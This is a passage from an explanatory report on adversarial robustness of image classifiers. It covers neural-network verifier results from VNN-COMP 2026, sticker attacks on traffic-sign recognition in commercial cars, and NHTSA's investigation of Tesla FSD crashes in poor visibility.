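At p = 2, the photograph is unchanged. At p = 8, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and 0.4 becomes 0.17. As p grows, the photograph approaches pure black and white in each colour channel.

They trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version, so the test images were of a familiar kind. Accuracy stayed much the same across versions with ordinary training, but accuracy under attack varied widely with adversarial training. Accuracy under attack also changed when they adjusted the brightness curve of CIFAR-10 photographs, as different lighting might. The same defence could therefore appear more effective on one set of photographs than on another set showing the same objects.

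Ding and colleagues also found evidence against image size as the main cause. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits. Robustness under adversarial training differed greatly between this dataset and a version of it reduced to outlines, although both are meant to be harder than MNIST. They examined the distance between classes and how much room the bound leaves around each image, but neither fully explained the results.

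### The shape of the boundary between classes

The attacks and the training recipe may carry over because networks for digits and photographs fail in a similar way. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured where a network's answer changes around 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs (*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, 2026). For each photograph, they searched for the nearest point with a different answer, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions.

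The decision boundary was close in many directions. An L2 change of 0.25 along the nearest direction reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 1.91%, and the same change along the tenth nearest reduced it to 10.48%. Adversarial examples are therefore common enough that an attack doesn't need luck to find one.

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from the images. When images were shifted an L2 distance of 0.5 towards the nearest boundary, the ordinary network classified none of them correctly, while the adversarially trained one classified 65.4% correctly. The boundary also became flatter, which makes it easier for a gradient to point in the right direction. How a network was trained affected these measurements more than its architecture or its accuracy on unaltered images did.

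Paiton and colleagues repeated measurements on MNIST and report consistent trends. This is evidence that adversarial training has similar effects on both datasets, although networks trained this way on digits can also rely on thresholds. The consistency does not explain why the decision boundary is so much closer to photographs than to digits, relative to the bounds researchers use.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

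MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in so many ways that existing results cannot show which difference matters most. A more useful experiment would keep the network, the number of training images and the image size fixed, with ten classes in every dataset, and change only the pictures. One set could show digits in shades of grey on photographic backgrounds, and another CIFAR-10 objects in black and white.

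The bound on image changes, ε, would also have to be comparable across datasets. For each dataset, researchers could ask people to label altered images and choose the largest ε at which, say, 99% of the images keep their original label. They would then tune each defence on separate validation images, train it several times from different starting weights, and report both its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy.

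If robustness on the grey digits fell to the level of CIFAR-10, pixel values would be the main cause of the gap. If it stayed high, the variety of the objects would be a better explanation, and adding synthetic images to each set would then show how much of the remaining gap comes from a shortage of data. Running SortNet and the five other certified training methods on every set would show whether SortNet's jump from last place to first comes from the pixels, the objects or the size of the bound.

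## Can verifiers handle the networks used for perception?

The certified accuracies on photographs came from seven-layer networks and images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Systems that read road signs or guide aircraft use larger images and more complicated networks. Supporters of MNIST hope that verifiers developed on small networks will scale to these systems. The best public test of that hope is the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP. The leading verifiers can now prove properties of some large networks, but in most cases someone has shrunk the network, trained it to be easy to verify, or restricted the images to a very narrow range.

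### Rules and leading verifiers

In VNN-COMP, a verifier gets 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark set scores 100, which gives a set of 18 problems the same weight as a set of 1,080. The time limits for a set normally add up to at most six hours, so a set of 200 problems allows about 100 seconds each.

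Wrong answers carry a severe penalty. On a set of 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, the verifier NeuralSAT got 963 right and 86 wrong. The wrong answers brought its total below zero, so it scored nothing for the set.

The main track had 24 sets and a maximum score of 2,400. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and in 2024, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024). Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best verifiers still combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, uses the same combination.

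α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main track's 3,373 problems, but this does not mean that it could verify 94% of perception problems. Participants propose many of the sets and vote on which ones go into the main track. They also adjust their verifiers' settings to particular sets. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed several of the image sets, including those for object detection and vision transformers. The problems therefore tend to be ones that verifier developers consider worth attempting.

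### Results on perception networks

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the sets closest to perception tasks. "Inputs" is the number of values that can vary. For most image sets, this is the number of pixels times three colour channels.

| Set | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
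| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| MetaRoom, small camera movements | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Generated images of a vehicle | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |

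α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, nearly 500 times as many as the small digit classifier described at the start. This is weaker evidence that verifiers can scale than it appears, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Undecided ReLUs slow a verifier down, and there are few of them if the image can barely change.

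Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, and others allow every pixel to change. The proposer chose the pixels at random, so a one-pixel proof does not cover an attacker who picks a different pixel. Ruling out every one-pixel attack on a single image would take 50,176 proofs, one for each pixel. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the permitted changes, so readers cannot compare the all-pixel proofs with results at the usual 8/255.

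YOLO is a family of networks that find and label objects in an image. The competition's version is a much smaller network with the same output format as YOLOv2, and it takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. YOLOv2 normally takes images of 416 by 416, which have 64 times as many pixels. The small version divides the image into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 845 in total. A proof shows that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence under any permitted change.

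That guarantee is useful for a car that must not miss a pedestrian, but it still allows the detector to report objects that are not there, which could make the car brake for no reason. It also covers only the network's raw output, before a full detector filters the boxes and merges overlapping ones.

Verifiers did worst on traffic signs, where none proved any of the 45 problems. The networks in this set are binarised, meaning nearly all their weights are either −1 or +1. This saves memory and energy, which makes them attractive for cars. They sort German road signs into 43 classes, and the best two classify 95% and 96% of unaltered test images correctly.

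Many of these networks' answers are fragile. The set uses three images for each of three networks and tests each image at bounds of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. Only 27 problems use the three larger bounds, so at least nine of α,β-CROWN's 36 counterexamples are at bounds of 1 or 3. Each image is tested only twice at those bounds, so at least five of the nine images can be misclassified after a change of no more than 3/255, or about 0.012.

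Finding those errors was also difficult. Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples, PyRAT found one, and the other verifiers solved no instances. Binarised networks contain steps that jump from −1 to +1, which leave attacks without a useful gradient to follow.

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the others. These calculations multiply variable quantities together and apply softmax inside the network, both of which are harder to bound than a ReLU. To make verification feasible, the α,β-CROWN team used transformers with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters, and replaced one of the usual normalisation steps with a simpler one. ViT-Base, a standard design, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

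The resulting transformers classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. At ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound for CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of the 200 problems. The problems exclude images that were easy to verify and images for which an attack found an adversarial example, so the proportion proved is not an estimate of certified accuracy.

The residual networks are the most convincing cases with photographs. They have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and one is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems, and Vibecheck settled 89% of the TinyImageNet problems. The proposers had removed images that basic linear bounds could certify, so the share across all images would be higher. But they had also used those bounds to train the networks, which makes proofs easier, so the results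 do not show that a verifier could handle a network of this size trained only for accuracy.

Many of the TinyImageNet proofs took α,β-CROWN between 20 and 40 seconds. That is acceptable for checking a test set before a system goes into use. A camera that takes 30 images per second would take 600 to 1,200 in that time, so the verifier cannot check every image as a car drives.

The largest input in the competition has about 1.2 million values and belongs to a set named after Collins Aerospace. The set contains only six problems, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all of them, so no verifier proved that a property holds for an input of that size.

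### Taxiing with four inputs

Developers can avoid the problem of image size by using a generator, as in the slanted-digit problems. The competition's aircraft controller steers a plane along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers trained a generator to draw the view from the plane, then joined the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs:

- the plane's distance from the centre line
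- the angle between its heading and the centre line
- two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent other variation in the scene.

The verifier only has to consider these four numbers, even though the controller still receives an image. In each problem, the verifier must prove or disprove that the controller's output stays within a set distance of a simple linear formula's output throughout a small region of the inputs. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems, finding 59 proofs and one counterexample.

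The proofs cover only images the generator can produce. Two numbers cannot describe every combination of shadow, rain, glare and worn paint, and a real camera image may differ from the generated one even in good weather. A controller that stays close to a linear formula is also not guaranteed to keep the plane on the taxiway. Engineers would need a separate proof that every controller this close to the formula does so.

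When a network has so few inputs, ordinary testing may do almost as well as verification. SobolBox, one of the nine verifiers with a full score on this set, tests many points spread evenly over the permitted region, then searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds. This is not a proof, and its developer describes the answers as high-confidence but unsound.

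In a related set of 21 problems, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance from the camera, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. SobolBox got two of the problems wrong. It also reported as proved the one problem that both leading verifiers left undecided, and it received credit because no one had found a counterexample.

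### Camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre

MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. It starts with a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room, calculates what the camera would see from each position in a small range, and records each pixel's lowest and highest values. The verifier must then prove that the label stays the same for every image within those limits.

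Three verifiers settled 99 of the 100 problems, but these involve tiny camera movements, typically up to 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards, or a rotation of up to 0.00025 degrees. A robot travelling at one metre per second moves 0.00001 metres in ten microseconds. Each proof covers a range twice as wide as the limit, so it would take 500 proofs to cover one centimetre of travel, or 2,000 to cover one degree of rotation. These proofs would still not cover a camera that moves and turns at the same time.

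The pixel limits also allow images that no camera could take. When a camera moves, all the pixels change together, but the verifier has to let each of the 5,376 values vary independently. The proofs still hold for the real images, because they lie within the limits. The six counterexamples might be impossible images, so they do not show that a real camera movement would cause an error.

Setting limits for each pixel separately makes it much harder to prove that a network is robust to larger movements. As the range of movement grows, an object's edge crosses more pixels, and the limits start to include images in which the object is barely recognisable.

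### The cost of exact answers

Verification can take a long time even on networks trained to be easier to verify. For a new competition set, Kaulen trained six such networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (5%), and these timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing time.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Time-outs |
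|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 4.01% |

The time-outs can make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the standard one. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would be ahead, with 74.61% to the standard network's 72.62%. Better training may therefore appear to make a network less robust because the verifier times out on more images.

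Both CIFAR-10 networks at a bound of 8/255 had far fewer time-outs than those at 2/255, so a larger bound does not necessarily mean more time-outs. Training for the larger bound produces less accurate networks, but their answers are easier to prove or refute.

For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these problems, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. The CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so exact verification still takes a lot of computation on images only slightly larger than an MNIST digit.

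### Proofs about real numbers, computers that round

Even a correct proof may not hold for the network in use. Most verifiers model a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the computer in a car or plane rounds after each step. It may also add numbers in a different order between runs, because graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel units.

The order of operations matters because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. Subtracting first gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order could prove that the result is 1, but a computer that uses the first order would produce 0. In 64-bit arithmetic both orders give 1, so the problem can appear or disappear when the network moves to different hardware.

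*No Soundness in the Real World* extends this to a general proof. Interval arithmetic with careful rounding always gives bounds that contain the exact real result. Those bounds are guaranteed to contain the computer's result only if the verifier identifies which orders of calculation give the lowest and highest values. A sum with many terms has too many possible orders to check in practice. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the proof would still describe the ideal network.

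Earlier attacks exploited rounding in other ways. Jia and Rinard's 2020 attack needs the verifier and the deployed network to use different numerical precision. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical weaknesses in the mixed-integer solvers that some verifiers use. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes an altered digit classifier whose accuracy collapsed when it moved from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. Some related attacks respond to the order of operations, so they can work even when the precision is the same.

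If nobody has tampered with a network, rounding errors are usually small and matter mainly when the margin is close to zero. A verifier could allow for them by requiring the correct class to lead by at least a small amount, such as 0.0001, rather than by any amount above zero. This would not stop someone who designs a network to magnify rounding errors. That threat matters most to a company that buys a trained network from a supplier it does not fully trust.

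Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that verifiers for idealised networks can handle more than a million neurons, while general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks. The usual formats for sharing networks leave out details such as the type of arithmetic, so the file a verifier checks does not fully specify the deployed system. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in certifiers that use a bound on how fast a network's outputs can change.

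PyRAT's developers say its results account for floating-point rounding when it runs on CPUs. They do not claim this for GPUs, which PyRAT needs for large networks. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places, may work better because its rounding errors have a known limit. The deployed network would then have to use fixed-point arithmetic too.

### A stricter rule for counterexamples

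Rounding also makes it hard to judge the competition. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the problem's limits. Suppose a pixel may rise to 0.1 and the network first makes an error at 0.10005. One verifier could correctly prove that there is no error within the limit while another received points for a counterexample at 0.10005.

In 2026 the organisers required the altered input to obey the limits exactly. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program and checked the network's output. If the output missed the condition for an error by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the result could not be used to penalise another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this tolerance as a compromise, because a borderline counterexample might be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

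The main track still produced 1,135 incorrect answers:

| Verifier | Incorrect answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Most sets it entered, including 661 on sentences |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentences, 8 on planted counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentences, 4 on other sets |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
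| SobolBox | 2 | Generated images of a vehicle |
| CORA | 1 | Logic formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Planted counterexamples |

Five verifiers, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no errors. The table counts missing and invalid counterexamples as errors, as well as false proofs, which are much more dangerous for anyone who relies on a verifier. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. α,β-CROWN's one error was probably also an invalid counterexample, since no other verifier found a valid counterexample that could have shown a proof to be false.

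The judges can usually detect a false proof only when another verifier finds a counterexample. No one found a counterexample for VGG-16, the small YOLO detector or the vision transformers, so a false proof on those sets would have gone unnoticed.

This makes one result on the vision transformers hard to interpret. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and took first place on that set. It may have a better method for transformers, but it gave incorrect answers on two simpler sets, and the α,β-CROWN team had removed nearly all the images that could have exposed a mistake. Brix and colleagues report an earlier case from the 2024 contest, when the α,β-CROWN team found that the verifier Marabou gave unsound results on vision transformers. The commercial solver Marabou used could report that no counterexample existed on problems where one was expected.

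### Problems with known answers

Two sets test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles into networks, where each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The network's output reaches a certain value only if some way of making each letter true or false meets every condition. The proposer made 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the right answers were known in advance. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100.

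SoundnessBench contains image-like problems with planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and Vibecheck 39. SuperSimple, which relies on an ordinary PGD attack, found none. On these networks, a failed PGD attack would have been very misleading evidence of robustness.

These tests cover only simple components, mainly fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs. A verifier that passes them could still have a bug in how it handles softmax or attention, which the vision transformers use. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a written proof for every claim that no counterexample exists. A separate, much simpler program could then check each step, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier that found the proof.

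## Do small-perturbation errors predict failures of systems in use?

A proof about a network covers only one component of a car or aircraft, but an accident depends on the rest of the system too. No known study has counted the failures of a road product that uses a defence first developed on a digit classifier. The evidence on whether small-perturbation errors predict real failures is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from altered road signs, tests on commercial cars and official crash records.

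### From a changed pixel to an accident

In a typical driving system, an error has to get through several stages before it can cause an accident:

1. The camera records the scene at a certain distance, angle and exposure.
2. Image processing adjusts the brightness and colours, and often shrinks the image.
3. A detector finds objects in the image and labels them.
4. A tracker compares detections over several frames, drops those that appear only briefly and fills in short gaps.
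5. In some cars, the software also uses radar, laser scanners or a map.
6. Planning software decides what the car should do, and control software steers and brakes.
7. In a driver-assistance system, the driver can still step in.

Each stage can remove an error. A pattern that changes pixels by 2/255 in a stored image may disappear when someone prints it and photographs it from 30 metres away. An attacker who alters the camera's digital output avoids that problem but needs access to the car's electronics.

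The car's own movement also matters, because slowing down changes the images it takes next. A test on a fixed set of images therefore cannot show how the encounter would end. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks that hide stop signs or pedestrians from a detector. It ran them on four detectors, together with the tracking, planning and control that would follow, and measured success by outcomes such as collision rates. It found design flaws that made earlier attacks less effective against a whole system. It also introduced SysAdv, an attack designed with the whole system in mind, so attackers are not limited to the older, weaker attacks.

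### Errors that must persist over several frames

Suppose a car's camera records 20 frames per second, and the car acts on a road sign only after its detector reads the sign the same way in several frames in a row. The detector misreads the sign in 10% of frames, always with the same wrong reading.

Suppose a detector misreads 10% of frames on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that k particular frames are all wrong is 0.1ᵏ. But the errors may share a cause. Suppose something such as glare makes the detector misread 95% of the frames on 10% of approaches, and it misreads about 0.6% on the others. The average is still 10%, but the chance that k particular frames are all wrong is about 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ when k is 3 or more.

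| Wrong frames in a row | Independent errors | Recurring errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 6.0% |

The car processes 60 frames during a three-second approach, and a run of five errors could start at any of the first 56. The chance of at least one such run is about 0.05% if errors are independent and about 10% if they recur.

Waiting for several frames to agree is a very good defence against sensor noise because the noise changes from one frame to the next. It does little against a sticker, fog or a low sun, which will still be there in the next frame. A small pixel change calculated for one frame may fail on the next because the sign has moved within the image, but an attacker who controls the camera's output can calculate a new change for each frame.

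Robust accuracy and certified accuracy score each image separately, so they don't measure whether errors recur. In this example, two detectors have the same error rate per frame, but one misleads the car about 200 times as often as the other.

### Stickers and printed signs

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that stickers on a real stop sign could make a detector miss it. Their attack, RP2, searches for a single pattern that works from many distances and angles. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a published success rate for RP2 of 63.5% on the detector it was designed for and 18.9% on other detectors.

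A sticker can cover red paint with black or white, which changes some pixels by most of their range and leaves the rest unchanged. A certificate for small perturbations, such as ε = 8/255, does not apply to this change. Like PGD, sticker attacks search for a pattern that exploits the network's errors. They test whether errors found this way matter outside the laboratory, but they test pixel bounds only indirectly.

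*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes speed-limit signs printed with patterns meant to be hard for people to notice. The researchers had no access to the car's network, but they report that the signs consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in real driving. They call this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier.

### Four commercial cars

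In a study presented at NDSS 2025, a computer-security conference, Wang and colleagues examined whether such results hold for commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the American market. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits; one did both.

The researchers tried to hide signs from the cars with RP2 and two later attacks, which they call SIB and FTE. They could not see inside the commercial systems, so they used transfer attacks, designing each attack's stickers against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and then putting them on real signs in front of the cars. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of a car with a sign, running each three times. The cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run.

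| Attack | Success on other models, as first published | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE's inventors had reported success against a commercial car whose model they did not name, but their attack failed against all four cars here.

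One car was more vulnerable than average. Anyone with a public detector and a printer could have reliably hidden a stop sign from it, even though the published transfer rate for one of the two attacks was below 20%. This is serious because an attacker only needs a method that works on the car he wants to fool.

The failures are harder to interpret, because a combination that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. All the tests took place at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. But they count all sales of five brands, including one they did not test, and assume that one model can represent a whole brand.

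### How sign memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory for signs may be a major reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds.

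An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed throughout the approach, because one good look is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. If the car has m chances to store a sign, and f(i) is the attack's success rate at chance i, Wang and colleagues estimate that

hiding a sign succeeds with probability f(1) × f(2) × … × f(m), and

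planting a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m)).

With five chances and a success rate of 50% at each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and planting succeeds 96.9% of the time. The average success rate over all frames would be 50% for both.

A car has m = d/(v × t) opportunities to detect a sign, where d is the distance at which it can first read the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to store the sign. Wang and colleagues tested three hiding attacks on the detectors they were designed for, at six distance ranges of five metres each. RP2 worked on every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but on only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, so a car would have a good chance of detecting the sign shortly before reaching it.

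These formulas assume that the chances are independent, which may be wrong for stickers, for example. The next table compares the researchers' estimates, which average over three speeds and 20 possible values of t, with two simpler calculations that assume the car gets exactly one chance in each five-metre stretch. The last column gives the highest possible figure if errors recur together, which is the success rate in the stretch where the attack succeeds least often.

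| Attack | Average over all frames | Estimate by Wang and colleagues | Six independent chances | Six chances, errors recur together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 0.65% | up to 10.0% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 39.0% | up to 56.6% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0.08% | up to 3.1% |

Recurring errors make a large difference to RP2, but even the highest figure is far below RP2's average of 56.8%. A success rate averaged over frames is therefore still a poor predictor of whether a car with sign memory will miss a sign.

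False signs are a bigger worry. For SIB, Wang and colleagues estimate that planting a false sign succeeds 87.6% of the time on the detector the attack was designed for and 64.2% on other detectors, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding a real one. They calculated these rates by applying the formula to results from public detectors. On the four cars they tested only hiding attacks, so the 6.67% result does not show that the cars would resist a false sign.

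Sign memory also cannot explain all the results on the cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Other differences between commercial and public detectors must matter, but nobody outside the manufacturers can inspect them.

The low speed of the tests probably helped the cars with memory, so a sticker that failed in the car park might work on a road. At 5 miles per hour, the last 30 metres take about 13 seconds, compared with about 2.2 seconds at 30 miles per hour. Suppose a car needs one second to store a sign, and an attack has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second. By the formula, the attack would succeed 5% of the time at 5 miles per hour and 61% at 30.

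### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

None of these studies involves a crash, and most of the failures that regulators have recorded differ from the errors these studies examine. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* cites a fatal crash in which a Tesla failed to detect an unaltered white truck against a bright sky.

The best-documented current case also involves Tesla. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies entirely on cameras, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after four crashes in poor visibility. The agency wanted to know whether FSD can detect and respond to such conditions, and whether similar crashes had occurred.

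By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The suspected defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

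Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. A second type of sensor helps most when its errors are independent of the camera's, and fog or glare affects radar much less than it affects a camera. More frames from the same camera help less because they all contain the same glare. Tesla began work on an update to its visibility detection in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

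NHTSA has since turned the investigation into an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, and that six more crashes may be related. In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between the first sign of an obstruction, the system's recognition of it and a warning to the driver. It also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

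NHTSA's investigation appears to still be open. A timeline of events up to October 2026 in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* lists neither a recall nor a closure. The agency has raised concerns about the software but has not concluded that it is defective.

Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes also requires the distance driven. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. The count may be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling made it hard to identify every relevant crash.

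It is often hard to tell whether perception was at fault. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 after more than 50 reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws, which it says appears to happen most often at intersections. A car can run a red light because it misread the signal, or because it read the signal correctly and then made a bad decision. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car at an emergency scene in California. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the software was active, according to Digital Trends.

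### Whether robustness to small changes predicts robustness to others

Glare can change pixels by far more than 8/255. Thick fog can remove a vehicle from the image, and then no classifier can detect it, even one that is robust to small changes. In milder fog, where the vehicle is still faintly visible, a robust network might do better if robustness to small changes tends to come with robustness to fog.

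The answer so far varies with the dataset. Adversarial training made classifiers less accurate on the corrupted digits of MNIST-C but has improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. Any single correlation between small-perturbation errors and other failures would therefore depend heavily on the images and networks tested.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* reports results for larger systems, including six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services and four driving networks. Its program, VeriVis, applies ordinary changes to images, such as rotation, blur and altered lighting. A driving network had to keep its steering angle almost the same when only the lighting changed.

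VeriVis tests every distinct image that a change such as rotation can produce. A rotation angle can take infinitely many values, but pixels are stored as whole numbers, so many angles produce the same image. For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, testing at most 95,496 angles covers every rotation of up to two degrees in either direction. VeriVis uses only the system's outputs, so it also works on commercial services whose networks are secret.

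VeriVis found thousands of errors, up to 64.8 times more than gradient-based methods did, and could rule out errors for an average of only 31.7% of the test images. This shows that a gradient search can miss most of the errors that ordinary changes cause, so a good result under such a search is weak evidence of safety in changing light. The ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous ordinary changes are, because the error count depends on how many versions of each image a program tries. Retraining on the errors that VeriVis found reduced the average number of errors by up to 60.2%.

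Even among sticker attacks, success in one setting is a poor predictor of success in another. Wang and colleagues tested three attacks on six public detectors that the attacks had not been designed for. RP2 did best at 42.6%, followed by SIB at 38.9% and FTE at 35.7%. The transfer rates in the original papers are in the opposite order. The original researchers used different target models, which may fully explain the reversal. If so, a published transfer rate depends mostly on which models the researchers tested.

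### A real weakness or a rare cause of harm

People who take small-perturbation errors seriously can point to the car that missed a stop sign in every run of two attacks. Researchers had found the attack patterns on public detectors, using the same kind of search that finds adversarial digits, and the patterns also worked on a product they could not inspect. A network that misses a stop sign because of a few stickers is relying on something other than what makes it a stop sign, which could also cause errors on a dirty or faded sign without any attacker. On this view, adversarial examples are useful as evidence of this weakness even if nobody ever uses one on a road.

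The opposing view is that harm usually has simpler causes. The nine crashes NHTSA is investigating involve glare, airborne dust and similar conditions, and the suspected defect is that the system failed to detect when its camera images were unusable. Making the detector robust to perturbations within a small ε would not fix that. Engineers with a limited budget would probably prevent more crashes by adding another type of sensor or improving the warning to the driver.

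The second view has better support as an account of what causes accidents today. But crash records are biased because they cover only what investigators look for. An investigator can see fog in a video, but would have to run the recorded images through the car's own network to discover that slightly different sensor noise would have changed its output. The records also cannot show how often attacks would occur if they became cheap and profitable, and they help little in predicting what an attacker would do.

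Tesla could test part of this with data it already has. NHTSA has asked for video from the crashes, and the company has the networks that processed those images. Engineers could use the last few seconds before each crash to find the smallest pixel change that makes the network detect the vehicle it missed. They could then compare the size of that change with the smallest one that makes the network miss a vehicle in ordinary driving. If tiny changes restored the missing vehicles, the crashes would have involved something close to the errors researchers study on MNIST. If only large changes did, the images probably lacked the information needed to detect the vehicles, and robustness to small changes would not have helped.

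## What regulators and safety standards accept as evidence of robustness

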